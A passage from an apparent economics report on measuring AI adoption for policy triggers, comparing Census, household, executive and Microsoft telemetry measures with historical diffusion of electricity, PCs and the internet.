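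A short adoption lag also doesn't show how much people use a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do. Lags have fallen faster in developing countries than in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use has widened for technologies invented before 1990.

### First adoption and amount of use

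The logistic curve describes the number of people who adopt a technology well, but not how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) reached this conclusion from data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. The share of homes with electricity cannot go above 100 percent, but the electricity each home uses can keep growing for a century as people buy refrigerators, air conditioners and electric cars. Token volumes also measure amount of use, so fitting a logistic curve to them would impose a ceiling that may not exist.

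The two kinds of growth can be compared for AI at work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey US adults aged 18 to 64, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarizes the results. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of hours they reported saving rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

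Dividing assisted hours by the number of users gives a rough idea of how much each user relies on AI. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assisted around 15 percent of their working hours at the start of the two years and 16 percent at the end. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users. This is a little surprising, given how much the models improved over that period, and it suggests that changing how people work takes longer than getting them to try a tool.

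### Why effects come later

The electric motor is the best-known example of such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet raised productivity much, and found a precedent in American factories. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

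Part of the delay came from slow adoption, and part came from how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceiling, and belts connected every machine to the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a factory that still worked, so much of this had to wait until they built new ones.

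The Census Bureau's question about AI does not distinguish businesses that have merely added AI to their existing work from those that have reorganized around it. A 1910 survey that asked factory owners "Do you use electric power?" would have had the same limitation, because owners who had only swapped engines would have answered yes along with those who had redesigned their plants.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why official productivity statistics can move in the wrong direction at first. When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, it spends a lot on things that statisticians mostly do not count as investment, such as training staff and redesigning procedures. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to reorganize it around AI. Its output falls by about 5 percent while its hours stay the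 same, so its measured productivity falls even though it is building something valuable. If the new system later lets the same 100 people produce 10 percent more, measured productivity jumps, but the statistics overstate the improvement because they do not count the year of preparation as investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that after correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

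This is a reason not to wait for productivity statistics before triggering AI policy, since they may look worst when companies are preparing the biggest changes. But it gives only limited support for using adoption instead. A trigger set to go off when electricity supplied 5 percent of factory power would have done so two decades before the productivity surge. Governments rarely keep a program ready for that long, and by the 1920s most people would have dismissed the trigger as a false alarm.

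### AI compared with the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) is the most widely cited comparison of how fast AI is being adopted with how fast earlier technologies were. Its survey used the wording of questions that the US government had asked about computers since 1984, which makes the answers unusually comparable. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. Computer use had reached 20 percent three years after the IBM PC's release, and internet use had reached 20 percent after two years.

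AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. In the workplace, 27 percent of employees used AI after two years, and 25 percent used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for computers. Price is a likely reason. A home computer was a major purchase in 1984, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. In the version of the study published in 2026, overall AI use in late 2024 is revised to 45 percent, and AI is ahead of the PC at work too.

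These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues start the PC in August 1981, the internet in April 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic, and AI in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. But three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then would make 1984 the PC's seventh year, and AI would look much faster by comparison. One could just as well start AI in 2020, when OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. Then 2024 would be AI's fourth year, and its lead in the 2024 workplace figures would disappear.

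The slope of the logistic curve avoids this problem, because the only time it uses is the interval between two readings. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports AI use of 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The slopes below assume a ceiling of 100 percent for every technology.

| Technology | Share of people using it in the US | Slope per year | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
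|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 20% (1984) to 70% (2003) | 0.12 | 37 |
| Internet | 20% (1997) to 60% (2002) | 0.36 | 12 |
| Generative AI | 44.6% (2024) to 61.8% (2026) | 0.40 | 11 |

On this measure, AI is spreading about three times as fast as the PC and only slightly faster than the internet. The comparison is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages and the AI figures cover less than two years. It also depends on the share of adults assumed to eventually use generative AI. If that share is only 80 percent, AI's slope is 0.57.

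### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not think such figures show AI transforming the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and the slower process in which people and organizations change how they work. AI research can speed up invention without doing much to speed up that slower process. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. Many of the systems that courts, insurers and welfare agencies use to predict people's behavior still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

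They also object that the comparison with the PC leaves out the price of a computer in the 1980s and makes no distinction between someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who uses it all day. In an early version of the study by Bick and colleagues, about 40 percent of adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

More recent evidence mostly supports them on the depth of use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Of their firms, 69 percent actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years. The St. Louis Fed's *What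 Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40 percent of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only about a quarter of people who use generative AI do so every day.

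Narayanan and Kapoor probably lean too heavily on the history of electricity. A factory owner in 1905 had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an accounting firm doesn't need one to get the full benefit of AI. Unlike electric motors, AI systems can also do some of the work of their own adoption, such as rewriting old software to work with the new tools. If companies are slow to adopt AI mainly because integration takes skilled labor, better AI should speed them up, but it may hardly help if they are slow because of liability, regulation or managers' reluctance to give up control.

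An adoption trigger based on first use will go off many years early if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it could leave very little warning time if depth of use catches up quickly. Tracking hours of use as well as the number of users would help show which is happening.

### The ceiling problem

A trigger's designer also has to guess where adoption will stop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI around the turn of the year. Six months later the Bureau's business survey showed about 21 percent. If every firm will eventually use AI, the straight-line form of the logistic gives

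$$b = \frac{\ln(21/79) - \ln(18/82)}{0.5} \approx 0.38$$

At 50 percent the logarithm is zero, so the time to get there from 21 percent is

$$\frac{-\ln(21/79)}{0.38} \approx 3.5 \text{ years.}$$

If the ceiling is 40 percent, adoption never reaches 50 percent at all, and a trigger set there would never go off.

The latest figures imply a shorter time to 50 percent adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that reproduces the survey results, lists 17.3 percent of firms as using AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the slope is now 0.50 and adoption reaches 50 percent in about 2.2 years, around the end of 2028. Averaging three readings at each end to reduce chance variation gives almost the same date. With a ceiling of 40 percent, adoption still never reaches 50 percent.

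The table compares the two curves that pass through the November 2025 and October 2026 figures.

| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| October 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| April 2027 | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| October 2027 | 35.1% | 31.5% |
| October 2028 | 47.2% | 35.8% |

In late April 2026 the curves differ by 0.3 percentage points, and the survey is much too noisy to detect that. For example, the measured rate fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February, though so many firms are unlikely to have given up AI in two weeks. The readings around late April were 19.8 and 19.5 percent, about a point below both curves. The gap between the curves will not be obvious until well into 2027.

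There are some hints that the ceiling is above 40 percent. With a 40 percent ceiling, growth should be fastest at 20 percent adoption and then slow. Instead, adoption rose by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the next 24. The survey's older results also fit a high ceiling. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that adoption, as measured by the Bureau's earlier, narrower question, rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. A ceiling of 100 percent gives a slope of about 0.5 for that period, the same as for the past year. With a ceiling of 40 percent, the slope would have risen from less than 0.6 to more than 0.8. This comparison is weak evidence because the narrower question may have a lower ceiling.

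Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six consecutive surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Small firms far outnumber large ones, so the national ceiling depends mostly on them, much as the ceiling for corn in Nebraska depended on the dry land in the west. A trigger based on the share of workers whose employer uses AI would give large firms more weight and reach any given threshold sooner than one based on the share of firms.

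The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of curve. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. A 50 percent trigger based on payments would already have gone off, two years before the earliest date the Census figures suggest. The executives in the Stanford lab's data seem to think first adoption is nearly complete. A net 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

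The ceiling can also change over time. Griliches expected his to move as seed companies introduced better hybrids. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, tested this idea on American wheat. A model that allowed for a changing ceiling, improvements in the technology and farmers who stopped using it fitted the data better than the ordinary logistic. All three are plausible for AI. But a few years of data are not enough to estimate so many unknowns, so the model is better at explaining past adoption than at setting a threshold in advance.

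Asking firms about their plans avoids the ceiling. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 percent of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had risen about as much as they expected, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Around the turn of 2026, firms' plans implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and the July readings were 21.5 and 21.8 percent. More recently, firms have underestimated their adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI six months later, but by early October the share was already 24.6 percent. A six-month forecast is also too short for a government that needs ten months to set up a retraining program.

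## Counting the firms and people who use AI

A law that took effect "when 25 percent of businesses use AI" would leave its most important term, "use", undefined. Around the end of 2025, reputable surveys of the US economy put adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. The surveys counted different things and sampled different people, so anyone designing a trigger has to know what each figure measures before choosing one.

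### The Census Bureau's business survey

The lowest of the three figures comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year, the US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels. It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks. The survey covers businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts. It excludes farms, government offices, and self-employed people without staff.

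The Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. It publishes the answers every other Thursday. The chart in Poleg's *Firms using AI* uses the Bureau's file, and by September 1, 2026 it already included the two weeks that ended on August 23. If AI use crossed a trigger's threshold, the result could therefore be public within about a month. The hypothetical call-center trigger allowed five months for the same steps.

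Single readings are noisy. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a staff note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025. In a simple random sample of that size, chance alone would move a rate of 18 percent by about half a percentage point either way. The true error is larger, partly because consecutive readings come from different panels. Allen averages four rounds for this reason, and Willison averages six, which covers every panel once. A six-round average reflects adoption about five weeks before the latest reading. Adoption rose by roughly 0.16 points a week between November 2025 and October 2026, so the average would have lagged by about 0.8 points, a small drawback given that averaging reduces false alarms.

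Industry figures are much noisier. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives standard errors of about 1 to 3 points for them. With a standard error of 2 points, two readings must differ by about 5.5 points before one can be confident of a change. A trigger for one industry would need an average over a long period or a wide margin.

A larger worry is that most businesses don't answer. During the winter of 2025–26, about 117,000 did, a response rate of around 10 percent according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau can correct for differences in size and industry between those who answer and those who don't, but it is harder to correct for an interest in technology. Suppose that 18 percent of firms use AI and that these firms are one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest. The survey would then show

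$$\frac{0.18 \times 1.5}{0.18 \times 1.5 + 0.82} \approx 25\%.$$

The bias could equally be in the other direction. If it stays constant, the trend is still informative even when the level is wrong, but whether adoption crosses a fixed threshold depends on the level.

AI use also varies a lot by firm size and sector. In the release of October 22, 2026, Willison's averages were 23.8 percent for firms with 20 to 49 employees, 27.9 percent for those with 50 to 99, and 33.5 percent for those with 100 to 249. The U.S. Census Bureau found that between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In early May, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail. Use has grown quickly in health care and social assistance, from 18.1 percent of businesses in November 2025 to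 27.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied.

The Bureau occasionally adds longer sets of questions. It ran the latest AI supplement from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026 and published the results on May 7, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The supplement covers 15 business functions, from finance to research. Of the 18 percent of firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing, where 52 percent of these firms used AI, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent. An adopter may therefore be a firm where one person writes advertisements with a chatbot. In information, finance and professional services, at least half of very large firms used AI.

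### A change of wording

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services," a wording it chose to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then broadened the question to cover any business function. Reported use almost doubled from one version to the next, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Poleg plots the two versions as separate lines so that readers don't mistake the jump for a sudden doubling in firms' AI use.

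The jump varied by industry. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 10.6 points (47 percent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 percent) in manufacturing. These numbers imply that professional services went from about 23 to 33 percent and manufacturing from about 5 to 12 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that a law firm's product consists largely of documents, so AI that helps to write them already counted under the old question. A furniture maker that uses AI only for its catalog could answer yes only to the new question. No single conversion factor can join the old series to the new, because the right factor is about 1.5 for professional services and 2.6 for manufacturing.

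A rule with a threshold of 15 percent, written in the summer of 2025 when the rate was below 10 percent, would have triggered that November even if no firm had changed what it was doing. Legislators could guard against this by writing the exact question into the rule. They could also require the Bureau, whenever it revises the question, to keep asking a random half of each panel the old version for several rounds. Comparing the two halves would show how to convert between the old and new rates in each industry.

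The new question is still the better one. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and expense software, had complained for almost a year that the old one missed most AI use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* contrasts official estimates of 3 to 9 percent with the company's own spending data, in which 46.6 percent of businesses used AI. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and the company has an interest in promoting its own index. But the size of the jump in November suggests that its complaint was at least partly right.

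The survey data may soon have another break. Willison reports that the executive order of September 2026, which promotes "Super Intelligence" as the government's term for AI, affects the Census Bureau. If the questionnaire uses that term, a plumber who writes invoices with a chatbot could easily answer that he doesn't use it.

### What firms expected and what they did

The question about the next six months could give earlier warning than the question about current use, provided firms know their own plans. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, compared the expected rates from 2023 onward with the actual rates six months later. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they expected.

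According to TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. The plans they reported in late 2025 were off by only about a point. TechInformed suggests that firms may be learning to judge what AI is useful for, but that a longer series is needed before drawing that conclusion.

On average the forecasts were within 2 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. An error of that size matters more when adoption is low. It is a tenth of a 20 percent rate, but it was two-fifths of the rate when only 5 percent of firms used AI. At the recent pace of growth, a 2-point error shifts the predicted date of crossing a threshold by about three months, half the length of the forecast. Accuracy also varied greatly by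 industry. In late 2025, firms in finance and professional services, where adoption is among the highest, underestimated how much their use would grow.

The change of wording also prevents anyone from scoring the forecasts that firms made in the summer of 2025. Firms described their plans in answer to the old question, but the Bureau measured the outcome with the new one.

The expected rate may be most useful for spotting a change in the pace of adoption. The Economic Innovation Group points out that it began to climb in August 2024, while current use stayed on its old trend. Current use began to rise faster at the beginning of 2025. A leading indicator should behave this way, but this is only one episode. Expected use could serve as the first stage of a two-stage trigger. An agency would begin planning a program when expected use crosses a threshold and spend money on the program only when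 actual use does, so a bad forecast would waste only some planning.

### Asking workers and executives

The 41 percent figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, the source of Bick, Blandin and Deming's household figures. This national online survey has run since 2020 and has included questions about AI every quarter since August 2024. Usually, between 5,000 and 6,000 people answer them. Respondents read a definition of generative AI that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, then say whether they use it for their job.

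In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used AI, but only 35.2 percent had used it in the past week, and 12 percent used it daily. All three numbers are adoption rates, so a trigger that refers to "workers who use AI" has to specify how recently or how often. A quarterly survey can also miss adoption crossing the trigger's threshold for up to three months, and processing the data adds further delay.

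Other household surveys differ on whether use is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares three that ask about generative AI at work. Use is still rising toward 50 percent in the Real-Time Population Survey and in Gallup's polling, but has recently fallen in a survey by Hartley and colleagues. This is not very surprising, since the samples are small and the questions differ. But a government should not rely on a single household survey when it could require two to show the same trend.

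The highest figure, 78 percent of firms, is from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to business executives each month. In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered questions about seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing, and text generation with large language models. The 78 percent is the share of firms, weighted by employment, that used at least one kind; 54 percent used language models. Much of this use was light, with the largest group of executives, 35 percent, saying they personally used AI for up to an hour a week. By April 2026, when Allen's note appeared, the survey had included these adoption questions only once, so it could not measure growth.

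In Europe, official statistics also show lower AI use than surveys of executives do. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics put the share of businesses using AI at 23 percent in September 2025, up from 9 percent two years earlier. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which includes the UK and Germany, reported AI use at 69 percent of firms.

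The EU's 20 percent and the American 18 percent are not directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which tend to use AI less. Removing them from the American figure would raise it. Eurostat's survey is annual, which makes it a poor basis for a trigger. If adoption crosses a threshold shortly after firms have answered, it will not show until the next year's results come out. The UK and American surveys are frequent enough to avoid that problem.

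### How one economy yields 18, 41 and 78 percent

The Census supplement is the best place to start reconciling these numbers because it produces both 18 and 41 percent from the same respondents.

| What the figure counts (US, around the end of 2025) | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | Businesses (BTOS) | 18% |
| Firms whose workers use AI for tasks | Businesses (BTOS) | 23% |
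| Employees at firms that use AI in a business function | Businesses (BTOS) | 32% |
| Employees at firms whose workers use AI for tasks | Businesses (BTOS) | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| Employees at firms that use language models | Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 54% |
| Employees at firms that use any of seven kinds of AI | Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 78% |

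Going from 18 to 32 percent requires no new information about AI. It only requires counting employees in place of firms. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but have 56.2 percent of the employees. Firms with fewer than 50 make up 95 percent of firms and have 26.6 percent of the employees. The effect is easy to reproduce with the October 2026 rates by firm size. If about 22 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI, the employment-weighted rate is

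$$0.562 \times 40.7 + 0.097 \times 33.5 + 0.076 \times 27.9 + 0.266 \times 22 \approx 34\%.$$

Weighting the same four rates by the number of firms gives about 22 percent. The employment-weighted figure counts every employee of a firm that uses AI, including those who never use it. A hospital with 5,000 staff adds 5,000 to the total even if only its billing office uses AI.

The next increase, from 32 to 41 percent, comes from asking whether workers use AI for their tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that workers in some firms do so even though the firm has not adopted AI in any business function. Other firms have adopted AI, but their workers do not use it for tasks, perhaps because it runs inside an automated system.

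The business survey and the worker survey both give 41 percent, but the match is a coincidence. The business figure is the share of employees at firms where at least some workers use AI, so the share of employees who use it themselves should be well below that. In the Real-Time Population Survey, however, 41 percent of workers said they used AI themselves, and 35 percent had done so in the past week. If both surveys were accurate for the same workforce, about 85 percent of the employees at those firms (35 divided by 41) would have used AI in the past week. This is hard to believe, because the St. Louis Fed finds that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it at all.

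The gap exists partly because the worker survey also covers people in government and the self-employed. Employers may also not know that their staff use AI. Allen doubts that unreported use by staff still matters much, because executives report such high rates. But the people who fill in Census forms may know less than those executives, and 10 to 11 percent of them answered "do not know" when asked about AI. The gap is large in manufacturing, where about 12 percent of firms used AI according to the Census survey, compared with about 40 percent of workers in the worker survey. Firm size explains some of that difference, but probably not all.

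The higher figures, 54 and 78 percent, come from executives. The 54 percent covers only language models, while the 78 percent also includes other technologies, so a warehouse that uses robots but no chatbots counts only toward the higher figure. The gap between the executives' 54 percent for language models alone and the Census figure of 32 percent for all kinds of AI is harder to explain. A list of named technologies probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, as Allen suggests.

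Allen considers differences in sampling and unit of analysis the biggest reason the surveys disagree. The Census supplement, published a month after the note, casts some doubt on this. Weighting by employment closes 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent. Most of the remaining 46 must come from the wording, from who answers, or from which firms choose to take part. This matters for a trigger because analysts can redo the weighting but can't recover what firms would have answered to a different question.

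Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of workers who do, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI through their employer. This is sensible, because a program to help small businesses adopt AI should use the share of firms, while one that prepares for changes in employment should use the share of workers, or at least weight firms by number of employees.

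### Microsoft's AI User Share

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Microsoft instead uses telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send to it automatically. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn these records into an adoption rate for each country, which they call AI User Share. In outline,

$$\text{AI User Share} = A \times D \times M$$

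where $A$ is the share of Microsoft users who use AI, $D$ is an estimate of how many people have a computer, and $M$ scales the result up to include phones.

For $A$, Microsoft counts visits to 19 listed sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, because people who barely use their computer would pull the rate down. Many users also refuse to share telemetry, particularly in parts of Europe. Where fewer people than average share it, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world's:

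$$\gamma' = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}}\,\gamma + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\bar{\alpha}}\right)\bar{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of users in the country seen using AI, $\alpha$ is the proportion of the country's users who share telemetry, and $\bar{\gamma}$ and $\bar{\alpha}$ are the world averages of each. In a country where $\alpha$ is half the world average, an observed share of 40 percent and a world share of 16 percent would give an estimate of 28 percent. If the country's true share then rose by 10 points, Microsoft's figure would rise by only 5. The method makes the ranking of countries more stable, but it slows a trigger in the countries where people value their privacy most.

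To adjust for computers, Microsoft estimates how many PCs and tablets a country has from the number of Windows devices and Windows' market share. It divides this estimate by the working-age population and rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. A country's adoption rate can therefore change a little because other countries bought computers.

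The adjustment for phones rests on weaker evidence. Microsoft takes each country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic and assumes that AI use follows the same ratio. To avoid counting people twice if they use AI on both devices, it treats the two kinds of use as statistically independent. If 20 percent of people use AI on a computer and 15 percent on a phone, the overlap is 3 percent (0.20 × 0.15) and the total is 32 percent. But people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be only 20 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to cause a slight overestimate.

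By this method, AI use among people aged 15 to 64 rose from 15.1 percent worldwide in the first half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In early 2026, the rate was 27.5 percent in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 15.4 percent in the "Global South." Microsoft published results for the second quarter on September 21. The rate was 18.8 percent worldwide and 33.0 percent in the US, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). If adoption had crossed a threshold at the start of April, the public would have found out almost six months later.

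Microsoft could measure changes in adoption much more quickly. Misra and colleagues observed China's rate rise from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, and they suggest that weekly or even daily tracking is possible where there are enough data. Their ranking puts China at only 15.4 percent because it averages in data from as far back as late 2024, before most of the increase. The recent data would have set off a trigger of 18 percent for China, but the ranking would not have.

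Microsoft's measure excludes AI features inside other software, such as office programs and business systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). This omission may matter more with time. If people stop visiting chatbot sites because AI is already in their email and spreadsheets, Microsoft's figure could level off while use keeps growing. Microsoft also assigns a regional average to countries with too little data for their own estimate, so a national trigger in those countries would depend on neighboring countries' data.

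Microsoft's US figure already looks low. Its 33.0 percent for the second quarter of 2026 is about half of the 62 percent of Americans who reported using generative AI at work or at home in May, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. People may exaggerate their use, but probably not by a factor of two. Surveys also count brief chatbot visits on work computers that send no telemetry, which Microsoft can't detect.

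User totals from the AI companies allow a rough check of the world figure. The world has about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 18.8 percent would mean that about 1 billion people use at least one of the listed services. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet announced in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people use both. If every Gemini user also uses OpenAI's products, the two companies have 1.2 billion users, or 23 percent of the working-age population. With no overlap, they have 2.2 billion, or 42 percent.

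These totals are not quite comparable with Microsoft's estimate because they are several months newer, include some people over 64, and may count a person with two accounts twice. If 15 percent of OpenAI's users were duplicates or outside the age range, its total would fall to about 1 billion and match Microsoft's. But that match would mean nobody uses only a rival product, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, where Misra and colleagues counted more than 195 million AI users in 2025. Microsoft's world figure is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a quarter or more. Its trend may still be reliable if the undercount stays about the same.

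### A threshold of 25 percent

The table applies a threshold of 25 percent to each measure.

| Measure | Latest reading | When the threshold would have gone off |
|---|---|---|
| US firms (BTOS) | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Not by early October 2026 |
| US employees at firms that use AI (BTOS supplement) | 32% (winter 2025–26) | On first publication, in May 2026 |
| US workers, use in the past week (Real-Time Population Survey) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | At the first survey, in August 2024 |
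| US employees at firms that use any AI (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | 78% (November 2025) | The first time the survey asked |
| EU firms with at least ten employees (Eurostat) | 20% (2025) | Not by 2025 |
| US working-age population (Microsoft) | 33.0% (second quarter of 2026) | At the first estimate, for early 2025 |
| Global North (Microsoft) | 28.8% (second quarter of 2026) | First quarter of 2026 |
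| World (Microsoft) | 18.8% (second quarter of 2026) | Not by mid-2026 |

For the United States alone, the dates are more than two years apart. In four of the eight rows, the first reading was already above 25 percent, so those measures would have given no warning. If Microsoft's world figure keeps rising by 1 point a quarter, it will reach the threshold around the end of 2027. The payment data on FRED Blog passed the threshold long ago and are now above 50 percent.

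Some of these results depend on small differences. Microsoft's figure for the Global North was 24.7 percent in the second half of 2025, 0.3 points short of the threshold, and the assumption about people who use AI on two devices could easily change the figure by more than that. The Census rate was 0.4 points short in early October 2026, and single readings can move by more than a point in two weeks. The rate could therefore trigger a rule based on one reading and fall back below the threshold two weeks later. A six-round average would cross the threshold about five weeks later but would be much less likely to fall back below it.

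The Census survey weighted by employment is probably the most practical of these measures for a policy about workers. It is fast, the questions are public, and the Bureau releases enough detail by firm size for anyone to estimate the weighted rate every two weeks. That rate was already about 34 percent in October, so a legislature that wanted advance notice would have to set the threshold higher, perhaps at 50 percent.

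## Measuring which tasks are done with AI

An adoption rate gives little idea of what work people do with AI. Even the Census supplement's question about workers' tasks, to which 23 percent of businesses said yes, counts a firm with one AI user the same as a firm with hundreds. A government worried about bookkeepers needs to know how much bookkeeping people do with AI. The companies that run the models can best find this out, because they have the records of users' conversations.

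### From conversation to statistic

Anthropic's Economic Index, whose data go back to January 2025, is the longest-running attempt to turn such conversations into task statistics. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) drew a random sample of one million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai. It drew another million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from the week of November 13 to 20, 2025.

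Claude sorts the conversations by reading each transcript and answering fixed questions, such as which task the user wanted help with, whether it was for work, and whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic's researchers see only the totals. To protect privacy, the system also keeps only categories with at least 15 conversations and five accounts.

The task labels come from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. More than 3,000 of these tasks appeared in Claude.ai conversations. The most common was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6 percent of the conversations and 10 percent of the API records.

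A label describes the work and not the person doing it, so a shop owner who drafts a lease with ChatGPT looks like a lawyer in the data. This makes it hard to tell how many lawyers use AI, but the label may still be right for studying whether lawyers are losing work, since the shop owner might otherwise have paid one. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT this way, for tasks outside their usual occupation. Among about 6,200 US workers, such tasks grew from 13.1 percent of their AI work in April 2026 to 25.9 percent in July, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site.

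### Delegating a task or working on it together

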